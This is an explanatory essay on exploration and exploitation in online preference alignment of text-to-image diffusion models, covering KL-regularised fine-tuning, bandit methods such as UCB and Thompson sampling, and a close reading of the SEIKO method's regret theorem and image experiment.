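# Exploration and Exploitation in Online Preference Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

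## Updating an image generator from ratings of its own images

Text-to-image generators learn from large collections of captioned pictures, which do not show which generated images people would like. Preference alignment trains a finished generator further so that people, or a program standing in for them, rate its images higher. It is online when the rated images come from the generator during this further training. Whoever runs such a method has a rating budget, the total number of ratings available, and must decide in each round which kinds of image to have rated. Exploration and exploitation both draw on this budget. Exploration means generating images whose ratings are uncertain or whose kind the generator has seldom tried, while exploitation means raising the probability of images that resemble those already rated well.

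### From prompt to image

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind many of the experiments in this field, does not work on pixels directly. One network compresses each training image into a latent, a much smaller array of numbers, and a second network, the decoder, can turn a latent back into a picture. Training adds random noise to the latents in varying amounts, and the denoising network learns to predict what was added. In the notation of Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *DiffExp*, the network $\epsilon_\theta$ minimises

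$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$ and $c$ the prompt.

Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts with a latent of random numbers, called the initial noise, and removes part of the predicted noise at each step. The prompt guides each noise prediction. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image. One complete run is called a rollout and commonly takes 50 steps. A different initial noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so the network's weights $\theta$ define a probability distribution $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ over images $x$ given the prompt $c$. In a flow-matching model, a close relative of the diffusion model, the standard sampler adds no further randomness, so all the variety for a given prompt comes from the initial noise.

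### What fine-tuning changes

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the generator on new pictures but keeps the noise-prediction loss. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to raise a numerical reward, replaces that loss. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial, begins with this contrast. The new objective is the average reward $r(x,c)$ of the images that the generator makes. Policy-gradient methods, which treat each denoising step as a decision, are one way to maximise it. The update changes the network's weights, often only a small set of added ones. The same initial noise then leads to a different picture, and if the update works, more starting noises lead to pictures that rate well.

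Reward alone is a risky target, because the generator can drift a long way from the model that pretraining produced. The usual brake is a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), a cost for moving the generator's output distribution away from a reference model's distribution. The reference is typically a frozen copy of the generator from before fine-tuning. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, write the combined objective as

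$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_c\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big],$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \Vert p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It grows when the fine-tuned generator often makes images that the reference would rarely make, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The best distribution under this objective is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\exp(r(x,c)/\beta)$, a result Uehara and colleagues also give. Suppose the reference makes two images equally often, and one has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The optimum makes the first image 2.7 times as often as the second when $\beta = 1$,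 and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference gives an image probability zero, the optimum does too, whatever the image's reward.

The penalty is optional. DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, maximises reward without it, while its contemporary *DPOK* (2023) includes it.

### The online loop and the fixed dataset

In each round of online training, the generator makes a batch of images, a rater judges them, and an update changes the generator's weights before it makes the next batch. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, used human raters. For a prompt such as "a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box", an evaluator looked at 64 images a round, marked each as good or bad in about half a second, and picked the best of the good ones. A small network converted those marks into a numerical reward for every image, and a reinforcement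 learning step used the rewards to update Stable Diffusion 1.5. The next batch started from initial noise close to the noise that had produced the good images. After eight rounds and 512 ratings, 75% of the cat pictures met the evaluators' conditions, against 42% for the original model. The 75% is an average of three runs, each with a different evaluator, and the runs varied a good deal (a standard deviation of 13 percentage points).

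In many experiments, no person rates the images. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the same cycle with eight images per prompt, but five scoring models rank the images, and each image's average rank determines whether it counts as preferred. The rollouts use only 10 denoising steps to save computation. Computing time, rather than an evaluator's patience, limits the rating budget here.

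Offline training, by contrast, uses a fixed collection of rated images and gathers no new ratings. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of choices between pairs of generated images. They counted 237,530 images as desirable and 690,538 as undesirable. No online study with human raters comes close to that volume; the cat experiment used 512 labels. The weakness of offline training is that as the generator's weights change, its new images resemble the rated ones less, so the old ratings become less informative about them.

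This difference determines how a method should treat uncertainty about the reward. Uehara and colleagues point out that a reward learned from a fixed dataset can be badly wrong about images unlike any in the data. For offline methods, they recommend pessimism, which means lowering the predicted reward where data are thin. For online methods, they recommend an uncertainty bonus that raises the predicted reward in the same places, because the method can generate those images and have them rated. Only online methods can therefore choose to explore, since offline methods collect no new ratings.

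The literature does not always label methods reliably as online or offline. Wu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*, list D3PO as offline, but Hiranaka and colleagues describe it as collecting some 5,000 human labels on its own images during training. If that description is right, D3PO is online.

### Forms of feedback

A rater can give a single image a numerical score, pick the best image from a large batch, or choose the better of two images made for the same prompt. A good/bad label is the coarsest kind of score. Liu and colleagues call the pairwise choice the most common form.

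Choices are not yet rewards. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every image has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c,A)}}{e^{r(c,A)} + e^{r(c,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c,A) - r(c,B))}}.$$

If image A has reward 2 and image B has reward 1, the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, so choices determine only the differences between rewards. A reward model, a network that predicts the rating an image would receive, learns by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice actually made. Here the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so the less likely choice changes the network more.

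Researchers often convert one form of feedback into another, which loses some information. Li and colleagues needed good/bad labels but had only pairwise comparisons, so they labeled an image desirable if it had won at least one comparison. An image that won one comparison and lost ten would still count as desirable.

Four reward models are often used in place of human raters. The LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive a picture is and ignores the prompt. PickScore was trained to predict general preferences from 584,000 pairwise choices in the Pick-a-Pic data. ImageReward was trained on 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators. HPS, the Human Preference Score, comes from a classifier trained on a large set of human choices. Developers typically build such models by fine-tuning a network that already relates pictures to text, such as CLIP, until its scores agree with the annotators'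 judgments. All four can disagree with any particular person, so an experiment that uses one of them mainly measures agreement with that model.

### One batch of eight

To illustrate the dilemma, suppose a generator makes eight images for the prompt "a lighthouse at night". Six show the tower from the shore, and an evaluator marks five of them good. The seventh shows it from directly above, and the evaluator marks that good too. The eighth is a smear, and the evaluator marks it bad.

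The shore view has five successes in six and the aerial view one in one, but a single label is too little evidence to trust a rate of 100%. If every true success rate was equally likely for each composition before the batch, Bayes' rule gives an expected rate of 0.75 for the shore view, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.96, and 0.67 for the aerial view, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.99. The chance that the aerial view has the higher true rate is then about 42%.

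Pure exploitation uses the next eight ratings on shore views, because 0.75 is higher than 0.67, and never examines that 42%. Exploration generates more aerial views now. Some may turn out badly, but the method finds either a better composition or a sound reason to drop this one. Bandit theory, the mathematics of such repeated choices, measures how well a method balances exploration and exploitation by its regret, the average shortfall in value against a chosen comparison generator.

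The loop can settle the question without anyone making a decision. Suppose an update weights each image by its label (1 for good, 0 for bad) minus the batch average of 0.75, so each good image gets +0.25 and each bad one −0.75. The shore views receive +0.5 in total and the aerial view +0.25, a large share for one image. But the aerial view gains more weight only if it appears again. If aerial views make up an eighth of the generator's output, the next batch of eight will contain none with probability $(7/8)^8$, or 34%. In such rounds only the shore views receive positive weight, and the aerial share tends to shrink. When that share has fallen to one image in fifty, 85% of batches contain no aerial views.

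Hiranaka and colleagues saw some of this with their human evaluators. When they started every new cat picture from noise near the single best pick, results varied widely between runs early in training, and the average success rate ended at 70.8%. Drawing half the starts from the best pick and half from all the good images reached 75%, and they adopted that split. With three runs per setting, this difference is weak evidence, and the early instability is more informative.

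### When no image in the batch is good

In the lighthouse case the aerial view had at least appeared once. Many current methods belong to the GRPO family (group relative policy optimization), which, as *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) explains, compares several images made under the same condition at each update. *CANDOR* (2026) writes out the weight that Flow-GRPO, the version for flow-matching models, gives to image $i$ in a group of $G$:

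$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(\text{rewards in the whole batch}) + 10^{-4}}.$$

If all the images for a prompt fail and get reward 0, every numerator is zero and their ratings do not change the generator. The same happens if all the images succeed. Dropping the subtraction does not help when they all fail, because the update is then multiplied by a reward of zero. Negative rewards for bad images would push the generator away from what it has just made without indicating what it should make instead.

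If each image is good with probability $p$, a group of $G$ images contains no good ones with probability $(1-p)^G$. With 24 images per prompt, the number used to train the public Flow-GRPO models, this happens in 29% of groups when $p$ is 5% and in 79% when $p$ is 1%. Hiranaka and colleagues state that their method needs a model that already produces some matching images with non-zero probability, which the method then makes more common.

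Finer scores can hide this problem but do not solve it, because an update can only teach the generator from differences among the rated images. Chae and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the single prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", using ImageReward for the ratings. The scores varied from image to image, so the weights kept changing. But none of the images generated during training contained a bicycle, and the generator learned to change the style of its images without matching the prompt any better.

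A model can learn to solve a prompt it has always failed by training on other prompts. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, before and after Flow-GRPO training. An automatic judge that checks objects, counts, colours and positions supplied the ratings, and none of the 553 test prompts had appeared in training. The original model had failed 31 prompts about spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", in all 32 attempts at each. The trained model solved all 31, with an average success rate of 93%. (Thirty-two failures make a success rate above 9% unlikely, but the original model might still have succeeded occasionally with more attempts.) When both objects appeared in the image, the original model arranged them correctly 5% of the time and the trained model 98%. Zhang and Liu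 attribute the improvement to the fact that one network serves all prompts. The original model tended to ignore the relation word in every prompt, so learning from its successes on the relation prompts it could sometimes solve also corrected this fault on the ones it had always failed.

This does not help with a fault specific to one word. For the prompt "a purple bear", the original model always drew a purple toy, which the judge classified as a teddy bear and rejected. The model still drew a toy after training with the KL penalty. A version trained without the penalty drew bears that the judge accepted, but always in the same pale style.

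## Treating each image as a bandit choice

Bandit theory studies choices like the one between the two lighthouse compositions. Its name comes from slot machines, which are also called "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it.

A bandit problem has a set of actions and an unknown reward function $r$. In each round, a learner picks an action $x$ and observes a noisy reward $y = r(x) + \epsilon$ for that action alone. In preference alignment, the action is an image, or a kind of image, and the reward is its rating. The prompt is the context, which the learner sees before picking but does not control. A bandit model leaves out how the image was generated, so a whole rollout of fifty denoising steps counts as one action.

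Regret is the difference between the total rating a method would expect from always choosing the best type of image and the total it expects from its actual choices. Suppose images of type A have a true average rating of 0.7 and images of type B 0.5. A method that spends three of its first ten ratings on B has a regret of 0.6, or 0.06 per round. Some papers report the sum and others the average. If the sum grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the average falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$ and approaches zero. A greedy method, which always picks the type with the highest estimated rating, has no such guarantee. If type A happens to get a poor first rating, the greedy method may never try it again, and its average regret then won't approach zero even with more ratings.

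### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward and picks the action with the highest total. If the high total was justified, the learner has picked a good action; otherwise, the new rating reveals the error and shrinks the bonus.

The standard version describes each image $x$ by a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. After ratings $y_j$ of images $x_j$, the estimate $\hat r$ and the bonus $\hat g$ are

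$$\hat r(x) = \phi(x)^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\sum_j \phi(x_j)\,y_j, \qquad \hat g(x) = C\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)},$$

with $\Sigma = \sum_j \phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top$. The ridge constant $\lambda$ holds estimates near zero while ratings are few, and the multiplier $C$ sets the size of the bonus. If types A and B share no features, so that $\phi(A) = (1,0)$ and $\phi(B) = (0,1)$, the formulas become simple. A type with $n$ ratings that add up to $s$ has the estimate $s/(n+\lambda)$ and the bonus $C/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$.

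Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $C = 1$, and that A has nine ratings that average 0.7 while B has one rating of 0.5.

| Type and ratings so far | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, nine ratings averaging 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.316 | 0.946 |
| B, one rating of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.707 | 0.957 |
| B, after a second rating of 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 0.911 |

B scores slightly higher, so the method tries B even though its estimate is far lower. The second 0.5 rating raises B's estimate but lowers its bonus by more, so the method returns to A. If A's ratings keep averaging 0.7, the method chooses A six times in a row before A's bonus shrinks enough for it to try B again. If all of B's ratings are 0.5, B never gets more than nineteen, because its score then stays below 0.7 and A's score never drops that low. Exploration therefore tapers off without a preset stopping point.

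Shared features also let ratings of some image types inform the estimates for others. When B has one rating, a type with features $(0.5, 0.5)$ that nobody has rated has an estimate of 0.44, halfway between A's and B's. Its bonus is 0.387, down from 0.707 before any ratings, because each rating of A or B is partly evidence about it. Bandit methods need this sharing to work for images, because a generator almost never makes the same image twice.

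### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores through random draws instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible reward functions, draws one function from it, and picks the best action under that function. In the lighthouse case, it would draw one success rate for the shore view and one for the aerial view, then choose the view with the higher rate. The aerial view had a 42% chance of being truly better, so the method would choose it 42% of the time. As labels accumulate, the draws vary less and the method settles on one composition.

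Randomness helps when ratings come in batches. Thompson sampling, with a fresh draw for each of the next eight pictures, would choose an aerial view for three or four of them on average. The UCB rule chooses the same composition until a new rating arrives, so applied naively it would use that composition for the whole batch.

### When the feedback is a comparison

The scheme above needs numerical ratings. A dueling bandit works with pairwise choices instead: the learner picks two actions $a$ and $a'$ in each round and observes only which one wins. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, define the regret of such a round as

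$$R = P(a^\star \succ a \mid c) + P(a^\star \succ a' \mid c) - 1,$$

where $a^\star$ is the best action for the prompt $c$. If both actions are as good as the best one, each probability is one half and the regret is zero. Suppose the best picture has reward 2 under the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner shows a picture with reward 1 beside another with reward 2. The regret is then $0.73 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.23$.

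This definition penalises the learner for showing a poor picture even when the comparison was informative. Whether that is fair depends on who sees the picture. Liu and colleagues separate two goals that earlier work had often mixed up. A service that learns from its own users should minimise regret summed over all rounds, because every picture it shows affects them. A developer who pays annotators cares only about the final model and the labelling bill. Under this second goal, which bandit theory calls best-arm identification, the learner may show bad pictures on purpose.

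Which pair the learner should show depends on whether the goal is to serve live users or to learn from paid annotators. In both cases, Liu and colleagues choose one member of the pair by Thompson sampling. For live users, they choose the other the same way, so both are likely to be good. For paid annotators, they choose the other to make the outcome of the comparison as uncertain as possible under the current beliefs. Most training of image generators is closer to the annotator case, since nobody needs the images made during training.

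### Choosing among finished generators

Bandit methods are easiest to apply when the list of actions is short. Hu, Leung and Farnia (2025), in *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit*, treat whole text-to-image models as the actions. For each prompt, the algorithm picks one of two or three models and receives a score for the image that model makes. It learns which model to use for which kind of prompt, without altering the models themselves.

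The case for choosing a model for each prompt is that different models do better on different prompts. Hu and colleagues report such a difference between two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-α. Stable Diffusion scored higher on prompts with the word "car" (36.10 against 35.68) and lower on prompts with the word "dog" (36.37 against 37.24). The scores came from CLIPScore, which automatically measures how well an image matches its text, and not from human raters.

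PAK-UCB predicts each model's score on a new prompt from that model's past scores on similar prompts. It adds a bonus that is large when the model has been tried on few similar prompts, then picks the model with the highest total. Untried models get an infinite score, so each is tried at least once. Earlier contextual methods learned one set of weights for all actions, but Hu and colleagues fit a separate function for each model because every model receives the same prompt and only their responses differ.

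They proved that the total regret of a variant of the algorithm grows no faster than $\sqrt{GT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for $G$ models and $T$ prompts. This regret is measured against the best model for each prompt, which is a demanding standard. In the experiments, averaged over 20 trials, PAK-UCB beat the policy of always using the model with the best average score. However, the room for improvement was small. If half the prompts concern cars and half dogs, always using PixArt-α gives an average of 36.46 on the figures above, and picking the best model for each category gives 36.67.

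### Choosing among forty finished pictures

A short list of actions can also consist of images. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a best-arm method for pairwise choices. It generates a pool of candidates for one request, then asks the user a few questions to find the one they like best. In the image test, the pool held 40 images from GPT-Image-1 for a request such as concept art for a videogame hero. Half were generated from the request alone. For the other half, the model first generated different interests a user might have, then an image for each.

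UserAlign assumes that how much a user likes a picture is a weighted sum of 512 features from a network that relates images to text. It keeps every weighting that is consistent with the user's answers so far. Each question shows the picture that looks best under the most likely weighting, next to the picture that could beat it by the widest margin under any remaining weighting. The questions stop once that margin is small enough.

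Pădurean and colleagues prove that a cautious version of the method, which allows for mistaken answers, finds a nearly best picture with high probability. But this version narrows the set of weightings slowly, so they recommend one that treats every answer as correct and discards all weightings that contradict it. The recommended version needs fewer questions, but the proof doesn't cover it.

The evaluation used simulated users and then people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant made 20 comparisons between pictures, then judged the selected picture against a default one that the model had made without personalisation. The control method used random pairs for the comparisons and then fitted the same kind of preference model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people preferred the selected picture to the default.

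| Condition and number of comparisons | Random picture from the pool | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a described persona, 10 | 46.9 | 75.6 | 81.7 |
| Playing a described persona, 20 | 46.9 | 81.5 | 90.0 |
| Own taste, 10 | 42.3 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Own taste, 20 | 42.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

Each of the two question-asking methods had 120 sessions per condition, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points. Asking people ten questions clearly helps, since a random picture from the pool lost to the default more often than not. The evidence that UserAlign's questions beat random ones is weaker. The gap of 8.5 points for personas after 20 comparisons is a little under two standard errors. For people who followed their own taste, the gaps were 1.5 and 3.2 points, which chance could easily produce. Real tastes are probably less consistent than a role, and a method that assumes error-free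 answers handles inconsistent ones worst.

### From a fixed list to a generator that changes

UserAlign can never return a picture better than the best of the 40 in its pool. To go beyond the pool, a method has to change the generator, which makes the choice different in three ways. First, the learner can no longer go through the actions one by one, because a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels is an array of 786,432 numbers. Second, almost all settings of those numbers are meaningless static, which a list of finished pictures never contains. Third, the learner chooses a probability distribution rather than a single picture. It does this by changing the network's weights, and the pictures to be rated are random draws from that distribution.

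Liu and colleagues took this step for text with SEA, a method that uses an approximate form of Thompson sampling to train language models. Their experiments don't include images. Exact Thompson sampling would require a probability distribution over reward functions and a search through every possible answer. SEA replaces the distribution with an ensemble of small reward networks that start from different weights, and picks one network at random. Instead of searching every answer, it samples several from the current language model and selects the one that the chosen network scores highest. The rater compares the resulting pair of answers, and the language model trains on that comparison and on further pairs labelled by the ensemble.

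A reward model supplied the ratings in most of the experiments, and the language model GPT-4o-mini stood in for human judges in one. On a summarisation task, SEA needed between a half and a fifth as many ratings as an online method that compared two ordinary samples. As the theory suggests, the best way to choose answers depended on the goal. Drawing both answers by Thompson sampling gave the best answers during training, while choosing the second answer for its uncertainty gave the better final model. Pure uncertainty-seeking produced the worst answers during training.

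One of their comparisons illustrates the difference between a pool and a generator. An earlier method by other researchers learns a similar ensemble and uses it to pick the best of several samples, but does not update the language model. It stopped improving once the ensemble had settled, because the unchanged model could not produce better samples.

### SEIKO: collecting ratings and fitting the bonus

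*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest bandit treatment of diffusion models. Its method, SEIKO, is designed for images, proteins and small molecules. SEIKO starts with a pretrained generator, whose distribution is $p^{\text{pre}}$, and no ratings. The reward $r(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for anything the pretrained model could never produce. The formulas omit the prompt for simplicity.

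Each round $i$ begins with data collection. The current generator, with distribution $p^{(i-1)}$, makes new images, and the rater returns noisy ratings. The method adds these to all the ratings from earlier rounds. It then fits two functions to the enlarged dataset. One is the reward model $\hat r^{(i)}$, which predicts ratings by least squares. The other is the bonus $\hat g^{(i)}$, which has to satisfy a strict condition. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

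$$|\hat r^{(i)}(x) - r(x)| \le \hat g^{(i)}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that the pretrained model can produce.}$$

The bonus must therefore be at least as large as the reward model's error on every relevant image. Then $\hat r^{(i)} + \hat g^{(i)}$ is never below the true reward on those images, which is what it means for the method to be optimistic.

Uehara and colleagues give two ways to build the bonus. The UCB variant uses the linear formula from the worked example, with the square root capped at 1. They recommend using the last layer of a neural network as the features, and prove that this bonus meets the condition when the reward is linear in the features and the multiplier is large enough. The bootstrap variant randomly resamples the dataset several times, trains a separate reward model on each resample, and uses the highest prediction as the optimistic reward. Where ratings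 are plentiful, the models' predictions are similar, so taking the maximum adds little. They don't prove that this variant meets the condition, and refer instead to other work on the bootstrap.

### The update and its two penalties

In the last step of a round, SEIKO updates the generator without asking for any new ratings. It looks for the distribution that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\hat r^{(i)}(x) + \hat g^{(i)}(x)\big] - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\Vert\,p^{\text{pre}}\big) - \beta_{i-1}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\Vert\,p^{(i-1)}\big).$$

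The penalty with weight $\alpha$ ties the generator to the pretrained model, and the penalty with weight $\beta_{i-1}$ ties it to the generator of the previous round. The solution has a closed form. With $\beta$ short for $\beta_{i-1}$,

$$p^{(i)}(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r^{(i)}(x)+\hat g^{(i)}(x)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)\,\big\{p^{(i-1)}(x)\big\}^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\,\big\{p^{\text{pre}}(x)\big\}^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

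(Equation 6 of the paper, which states the maximisation, prints the plain reward $r(x)$ where the optimistic reward belongs. The algorithm and the closed form both have $\hat r + \hat g$, and the method could not use $r$ anyway, since $r$ is what it is trying to learn.)

Nobody can sample from this formula directly, because a diffusion model produces samples from $p^{\text{pre}}$ without revealing the probability of any given image. SEIKO therefore works with the denoising steps. Let $f$ be the drift, the direction in which the model moves the latent at each moment, and $\sigma(t)$ the amount of noise that the sampler adds. If both models start from the same distribution of initial noise, the penalty against the pretrained model becomes

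$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^T \frac{\lVert f(t,x_t) - f^{\text{pre}}(t,x_t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2(t)}\,dt,$$

which a program can compute as it generates. (The division by $\sigma^2$ rules out a sampler that adds no noise, such as the standard one for flow-matching models.) This integral penalises changes to the whole path from noise to image, whereas the closed form mentions only the finished image. Uehara and colleagues show that the difference disappears at the optimum. The best update changes how often each image appears but leaves the typical path to a given image as it was in the pretrained model, so the paths contribute nothing extra to the penalty.

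Because the reward model and the bonus are both differentiable, the method can backpropagate the objective through the denoising steps to update the weights.

The second penalty has a purpose that the closed form brings out when one applies it round after round. The regret theorem uses the weights $\beta_{i-1} = (i-1)\alpha$, so that the pull towards the previous generator grows stronger each round. (The theorem's own wording shifts the index by one; the proof needs this version.) Substituting these weights gives

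$$p^{(i)}(x) \propto p^{\text{pre}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[\hat r^{(j)}(x)+\hat g^{(j)}(x)\big]\right).$$

After round $i$, the generator is the pretrained model reweighted by the average of all the optimistic rewards so far, so a bad reward model from one round has a weight of only $1/i$ in that average.

### Why the bonus needs the penalties

An uncertainty bonus raises the scores of images the raters have not seen, and in the space of all pixel arrays, most of those are static. If the worked example included a type C of pure static, with no ratings and no features in common with A or B, its estimate would be 0 and its bonus 1. Its score of 1.000 would exceed B's 0.957 and A's 0.946, so a plain UCB rule would choose static for the next rating, with endlessly many other kinds of static to try after that. The condition on the bonus does not prevent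 this, because it holds only for images that the pretrained model can produce.

The penalty changes the outcome by taking the pretrained probabilities into account. Suppose the pretrained model makes A 60% of the time, B about 40% and C once in a million, and consider a first update with $\alpha = 0.1$. The closed form raises B, the uncertain but sensible type, to 43% and C, which is static, to only 1.6 in a million.

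But the result depends heavily on the penalty's weight, and with $\alpha = 0.001$ the same calculation gives C nearly all the probability. Uehara and colleagues instead emphasize that for any $\alpha$ above zero, the optimum excludes whatever the pretrained model cannot make, so exploration stays within what they call the feasible space. Strictly speaking, though, this excludes nothing if the sampler adds Gaussian noise throughout, as theirs does in the theory, because every latent then has at least a tiny probability density. The generator avoids static only when the penalty is heavy enough to outweigh the bonus.

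### The regret theorem

SEIKO measures the value of a generator by its average reward minus the penalty for leaving the pretrained model,

$$J_\alpha(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p^{\text{pre}}).$$

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta K$ over $K$ rounds, every comparison generator $\pi$ satisfies

$$J_\alpha(\pi) - \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K J_\alpha\big(p^{(i)}\big) \;\le\; \frac2K\sum_{i=1}^K \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^{(i)}}\big[\hat g^{(i)}(x)\big].$$

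The left side is the regret, which is how far SEIKO's generators fall short of $\pi$ on average. The right side is twice the average bonus on the images that those generators make. The bound does not depend on the bonus for images they never make.

The proof follows the logic of UCB. Optimism means that the true reward of $\pi$ is at most its optimistic reward. Each generator $p^{(i)}$ maximises the optimistic objective, so $\pi$ scores no higher on that objective, apart from terms that come from the penalty against the previous round. With the weights $\beta_{i-1} = (i-1)\alpha$, those terms cancel from one round to the next, and what is left of them is at most zero. The remaining regret comes from overestimating the reward of SEIKO's own images, and the condition on the bonus limits that overestimate to $2\hat g$. So a generator can have high regret only while it makes images whose predicted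 reward is uncertain, and having those images rated reduces the uncertainty.

How fast the right-hand side falls depends on how fast the bonus shrinks. For the linear model with $d$ features, Uehara and colleagues show that the right-hand side is at most of order $d/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The bound depends on the number of features but not on the number of possible images, which is why a bandit method may be able to handle such an enormous set of actions.

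The theorem makes several assumptions that are hard to meet with a real image generator. The bonus must be a valid bound on the reward model's error. The update must be solved exactly because the proof uses the closed form, but in practice gradient descent on a limited set of weights gets only part of the way to that solution. The rate also requires realizability, which means that some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward exactly for every image the pretrained model can make, and this is unlikely to hold for human taste.

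Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would be loose at realistic sizes. With 512 features, the number in the UserAlign test, and 15,360 rounds of one rating each, $d/\sqrt K$ is about 4, before any constants. The reward ranges from 0 to 1, so a regret bound of 4 excludes nothing. Far fewer features may matter in practice, and the paper notes that an "effective dimension" can replace $d$ for more flexible models. The theorem is more useful for explaining why the parts of the method belong together than for predicting how many ratings it needs.

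### The image experiment

For images, Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using the LAION aesthetic predictor in place of human raters. They trained on the names of 50 animals as prompts and tested on six others, including "snail" and "octopus". SEIKO ran for four rounds with 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 queries to the predictor, 15,360 in all.

The alternatives had the same number of queries. The non-adaptive baseline used them all on images from the original model, fitted one reward model and fine-tuned the generator against it. Guidance used the same kind of data but left the generator's weights unchanged and steered each rollout towards high predicted reward. PPO, a policy-gradient method, used the ratings without a reward model. Greedy was SEIKO without the uncertainty bonus and with $\beta$ set to zero.

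| Method | Images it had rated | Average aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| SEIKO with UCB bonus | From the changing generator | 8.17 ± 0.33 |
| SEIKO with bootstrap bonus | From the changing generator | 7.77 ± 0.12 |
| Non-adaptive | From the original model | 7.22 ± 0.18 |
| Greedy | From the changing generator | 6.24 ± 0.28 |
| PPO | From the changing generator | 6.13 ± 0.33 |
| Guidance | From the original model | 5.78 ± 0.28 |

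(The scores include a KL penalty with a weight of only $10^{-5}$.)

Both versions of SEIKO beat the other methods. Uehara and colleagues conclude that collecting ratings adaptively is necessary and that the KL terms and the optimism both help, but the table supports a weaker claim. Greedy also collected its ratings in four rounds from a changing generator, yet it ended almost a full point below the non-adaptive baseline, so adaptive collection on its own did harm here. The same order appears in the other two domains, where each method ran ten times. Greedy scored 3.62 against 3.66 for the non-adaptive baseline on proteins, and 0.72 against 0.82 on molecules. A likely reason, which the experiment does not test, is that without a KL term the generator quickly shifts towards whatever the first reward model overrates, and later rounds then collect ratings for a narrow set of poor images.

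Greedy also differs from SEIKO in lacking both the bonus and a KL term, so the 1.93-point gap between greedy and the UCB version cannot be attributed to either one alone. The table does not include a version with the KL term but no bonus, which would have separated their effects.

Judging by the published settings, the bonus seems to have done little in the UCB version. The multiplier $C$ is listed as 0.01 for images, and the formula caps the bonus at $C$, so it can add at most a hundredth of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Under the closed form, with the listed KL weight of $\beta = 1$, a bonus of this size can change the relative frequency of two images by no more than about 1% in a round. If the program left out the cap, an image with unit-length features in a completely unrated direction could have a bonus of 0.32, but only before the first thousand or so ratings had covered the common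 directions. The KL penalty therefore probably accounts for most of the gain. The bootstrap version is harder to judge because the disagreement among its four reward models depends on the data. For molecules, the multiplier was as large as the KL weight, so the bonus could have mattered more.

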